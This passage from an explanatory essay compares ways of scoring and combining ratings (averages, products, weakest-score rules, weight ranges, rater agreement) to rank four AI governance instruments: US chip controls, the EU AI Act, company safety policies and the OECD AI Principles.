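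### Adding, multiplying and taking the weakest score

An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so the OECD Principles can tie with chip controls despite having no enforcement. Multiplying the scores doesn't allow this:

- chip controls: 4 × 2 × 1 = 8
- AI Act: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- company policies: 1 × 3 × 0 = 0
- OECD Principles: 0 × 4 × 3 = 0

Multiplying the scores makes sense when each quality is useless without the others. This is partly true of enforcement and reach, since a severe penalty does nothing if the rule applies to nobody. Durability is different, because a company's safety policy can restrain it even while the company is free to rewrite the policy, as Anthropic's did with Claude Opus 4. A product of 0 therefore rates company policies too low.

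da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, compared 13 ways of combining scores, using invented data on the wellbeing of ten countries. Country C has a good income, decent health and education, and zeros for both environmental measures. Its average is 0.47, which is higher than country J's 0.44, although J has no zeros. If the weakest score decides, C gets 0 and J gets 0.19. Neither answer is wrong. Someone who thinks that money can make up for a ruined environment should use the average, and someone who doesn't should use the weakest score.

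The weakest-score rule gives chip controls 1, the AI Act 3, and the other two 0. Under this rule, a mechanism is only as strong as its lowest score, so improvements elsewhere don't count. A veto is less drastic. A government could exclude any instrument with no enforcement and rank the rest by their average scores. That would remove the OECD Principles and put the AI Act first, chip controls second and company policies third.

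The choice of rule also affects which improvement looks most worthwhile. Suppose officials had to consult the public before withdrawing a chip control, which would raise its durability from 1 to 2. The control's average score would rise by only a third of a point, but its product would double to 16. The OECD handbook likewise notes that multiplying scores gives a country with one poor score a stronger incentive to improve it.

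Multiplying the scores makes the ranking very sensitive to zeros. If a scorer gave the OECD Principles 1 for enforcement instead of 0, their product would jump from 0 to 12 and they would pass chip controls. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces low values with a billionth so that the calculation still works. Here that would leave company policies and the OECD Principles close to zero, so it wouldn't help much. The index also suggests comparing the rankings produced by adding and multiplying, which is more useful because a large difference identifies candidates whose strengths compensate for a serious weakness.

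### Ranking for each goal

The scores for reach measured something different for each instrument. Chip controls got 2 for their control over Chinese computing power, while company policies got 3 for covering frontier developers. Comparing the four instruments for a particular goal requires measuring reach the same way for all of them, so the table rescores reach for each of the three goals and keeps the other scores. The scale has no score for no reach, so an instrument that doesn't affect the relevant people gets 0.

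| Instrument | Slow a rival state's AI | Prevent a catastrophe caused by a frontier developer | Protect people affected by AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | reach 2, average 2.33 | reach 0, average 1.67 | reach 0, average 1.67 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | reach 0, average 2.00 | reach 3, average 3.00 | reach 1, average 2.33 |
| Company safety policies | reach 0, average 0.33 | reach 3, average 1.33 | reach 0, average 0.33 |
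| OECD AI Principles | reach 0, average 1.00 | reach 2, average 1.67 | reach 2, average 1.67 |

Chip controls drop to 0 for the second goal because they barely affect a domestic developer's safety practices. The AI Act gets 1 for the third goal because its rules for general-purpose models bind the companies that supply the models, not the employers and lenders who use them. The OECD Principles drop to 2 for the second and third goals because the relevant actors there are companies, and governments that adhere to the Principles have wide discretion over what to ask of them.

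Some of these averages are absurd. The AI Act scores 2.00 for slowing China, almost as high as chip controls, although its rules for models don't keep any chips out of the country. It scores that high because it is well enforced and durable, even though it serves other purposes. Chip controls likewise score higher than company policies for preventing a catastrophe, but only because American prosecutors are good at catching people who ship servers to prohibited destinations.

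Multiplying enforcement by reach, and reporting durability separately, avoids this problem. For slowing a rival, chip controls score 4 × 2 = 8 and everything else scores 0. For preventing a catastrophe, the AI Act scores 9, company policies score 3, and the other two score 0. For protecting people affected by AI decisions, the AI Act scores 3 and everything else scores 0.

Multiplying by enforcement seems the best of the simple rules, although it undervalues norms. Lawmakers wrote the OECD's definition of an AI system into several statutes even though no one enforced it, and a score multiplied by enforcement can't count that influence.

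The three goals could also be split further. Ball thinks the Biden administration's chip controls did reasonably well at holding back China's AI industry but are unlikely to stop an adversary that wants to use frontier AI as a weapon. If the goal were to stop such an adversary, chip controls would need a lower score for reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar point about controls built into the chips themselves, which have to do different things for a domestic regulator than for treaty inspectors.

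### Published rankings

Most published rankings cover a narrower range of mechanisms than these four kinds. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks existing US government powers by their likely usefulness for tracking and licensing frontier models and the hardware behind them. It places the export regulations among the most promising, along with the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. But the memo considers the export regulations as a way to oversee AI without new legislation, so their rank is weak evidence of how well they slow China's AI progress.

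*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on whether each of 27 safety measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Agreement was highest for reporting incidents and sharing security information (70% to 91%, depending on the risk), followed closely by risk assessments before release (70% to 86%) and outside audits before release (62% to 87%).

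The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them, so the comparison leaves out enforcement. The survey can help a legislator decide what to demand of developers, but it can't show whether a statute, a pledge or an accord is the best way to get it. Also, only 7.9% of the sample came from industry.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* comes closer to asking about value added because it was about where extra money should go. In October and November 2022, it asked 229 people who knew the field how they would feel about funding for 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. The answers are now very old, because they came only weeks after the first broad American chip rule and before ChatGPT was released or the EU passed the AI Act.

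In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They deliberately don't judge whether the proposal would work. A legislator could still use their method to see which aims a bill emphasises before scoring its leverage.

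Letter grades are easier to read but harder to check. One wiki gives export controls a B+, binding regulation a B− and voluntary commitments a C−, without stating any weights. The equal-weight ranking here instead puts regulation above export controls. The graders may have put more than 60% of the weight on enforcement, treated easy withdrawal as an advantage, or been thinking about China. Readers can't tell which, so they can't work out what the grades would be under their own priorities.

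### Where the arithmetic misleads

Averages treat the scores as quantities, although the steps on each scale aren't evenly spaced. Suppose active prosecution were really worth x points, with every other score unchanged. Chip controls would overtake the AI Act when

(x + 2 + 1) / 3 > 3, or x > 6.

Someone who thinks that the threat of prison changes behaviour far more than a fine that may never come could easily choose 7.

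Multiplication has another problem, which is that the ranking depends on where the scales start. If the same scales ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, the products would be 30 for chip controls, 64 for the AI Act, 8 for company policies and 20 for the OECD Principles. The OECD Principles would then be well ahead of company policies, although the two tied at 0 on the original scales and no fact about either has changed. The averages would all rise by 1, so their order would stay the same.

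The criteria also depend on each other. If the European Commission began to fine providers regularly, the AI Act's enforcement score would rise to 4. Fewer companies would then ignore the Act, so its reach score might also rise to 4, and one improvement would add two points. Durability overlaps with enforcement too, since companies have less to fear from a law they expect to disappear. The OECD handbook recommends looking at what two measures mean before deciding that they count the same thing twice, because correlation alone doesn't prove it. These criteria overlap only partly, so merging them would lose information.

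People also disagree about scores. Barnett and colleagues rated the cost of each proposed action themselves, on a panel with expertise in policy, law, journalism and AI. They could call an action cheap, moderate, expensive or unworkable. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

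Specialists choosing from four answers had an average kappa of 0.481, only about halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1).

That much disagreement could easily change the ranking of the four instruments. A strict scorer might give the AI Act 2 for enforcement, because the Commission has so far only asked questions, and 2 for reach, because so much happens inside companies. The Act's average would then fall to 2.33, the same as chip controls.

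A bigger problem is that each instrument stands for a whole family. If the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Al Ramiah and colleagues class as soft law, represented export controls, the family's enforcement score would be about 1 instead of 4. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have scored 0. Japan's AI Promotion Act would give statutes a 2. The AI Act's own rules on recruitment software, once they apply, should do far more for job applicants than its rules on general-purpose models. The ranking compares four instruments and doesn't show how export controls and statutes compare in general.

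### Orderings that survive

One remedy is to vary the weights and keep only the orderings that never change. Reasonable people might accept any weights that give each criterion at least 20% and at most 50%, so that none is trivial and none outweighs the other two combined. Call the weights e for enforcement, r for reach and d for durability. Chip controls beat the AI Act only if

4e + 2r + d > 3e + 3r + 3d, or e > r + 2d.

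That can't happen within these limits, because r and d always add up to at least 50% and e never exceeds 50%. The OECD Principles beat the AI Act only if r > 3e, which is also impossible, since r is at most 50% and 3e is at least 60%. Similar algebra shows that company policies always come last. The weights affect only the order of chip controls and the OECD Principles, and chip controls rank higher whenever enforcement gets more than a third of the weight.

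The scores themselves are uncertain too, so a more honest table gives ranges.

| Instrument | Enforcement | Reach | Durability | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 2.00 to 2.67 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 3 | 2.33 to 3.00 |
| Company safety policies | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0.67 to 1.67 |
| OECD AI Principles | 0 to 1 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 1.67 to 2.67 |

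The ranges are also judgements. For example, the upper end for chip controls' reach assumes that the lower estimates of smuggling are right, and the upper end for enforcement of company policies allows for California winning its lawsuit over OpenAI's safety promises.

When both the scores and the weights can vary, only two of the six pairs among the four instruments keep their order. The AI Act always ranks above company policies, and chip controls do too, except for a tie in the case least favourable to them. The AI Act no longer reliably ranks above chip controls, so the main result of the equal-weight ranking does not hold. The two remaining orderings also depend on treating durability as an advantage. If ease of withdrawal is treated as the advantage instead, company policies can rank above either the AI Act or chip controls.

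The method of combining scores can also vary. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) proposes giving each candidate an interval instead of a single result, based on how far strengths may offset weaknesses. With the original scores, the interval could run from the weakest score to the average. Chip controls would get 1 to 2.33, company policies 0 to 1.33 and the OECD Principles 0 to 2.33. The AI Act would get 3, because all three of its scores are 3. It would rank first however far strengths could offset weaknesses, but only if its original scores were right.

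*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, tested its robustness by moving its two largest weights by five percentage points. It also replaced its averages with geometric means, which multiply scores instead of adding them, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.982 with the original. Its repeated scoring is worth copying. Results for the 15 places scored at least three times typically varied by 4.39 points, so the index treats small gaps between adjacent ranks as possible noise. But five points is a small change in weight. In the example here, shifting the enforcement weight by that much would have left the AI Act in first place and missed both crossover points, at 14% and 60%.

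Several scorers would be better than one. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend measuring their agreement with a weighted version of kappa for ordered scales, which can give less weight to a disagreement between 3 and 4 than to one between 0 and 4. They also recommend keeping the original scores after the scorers agree on a common answer. If five scorers all rank the AI Act above company policies but split three to two over chip controls, a minister should hear about the split, because a consensus score would hide it.
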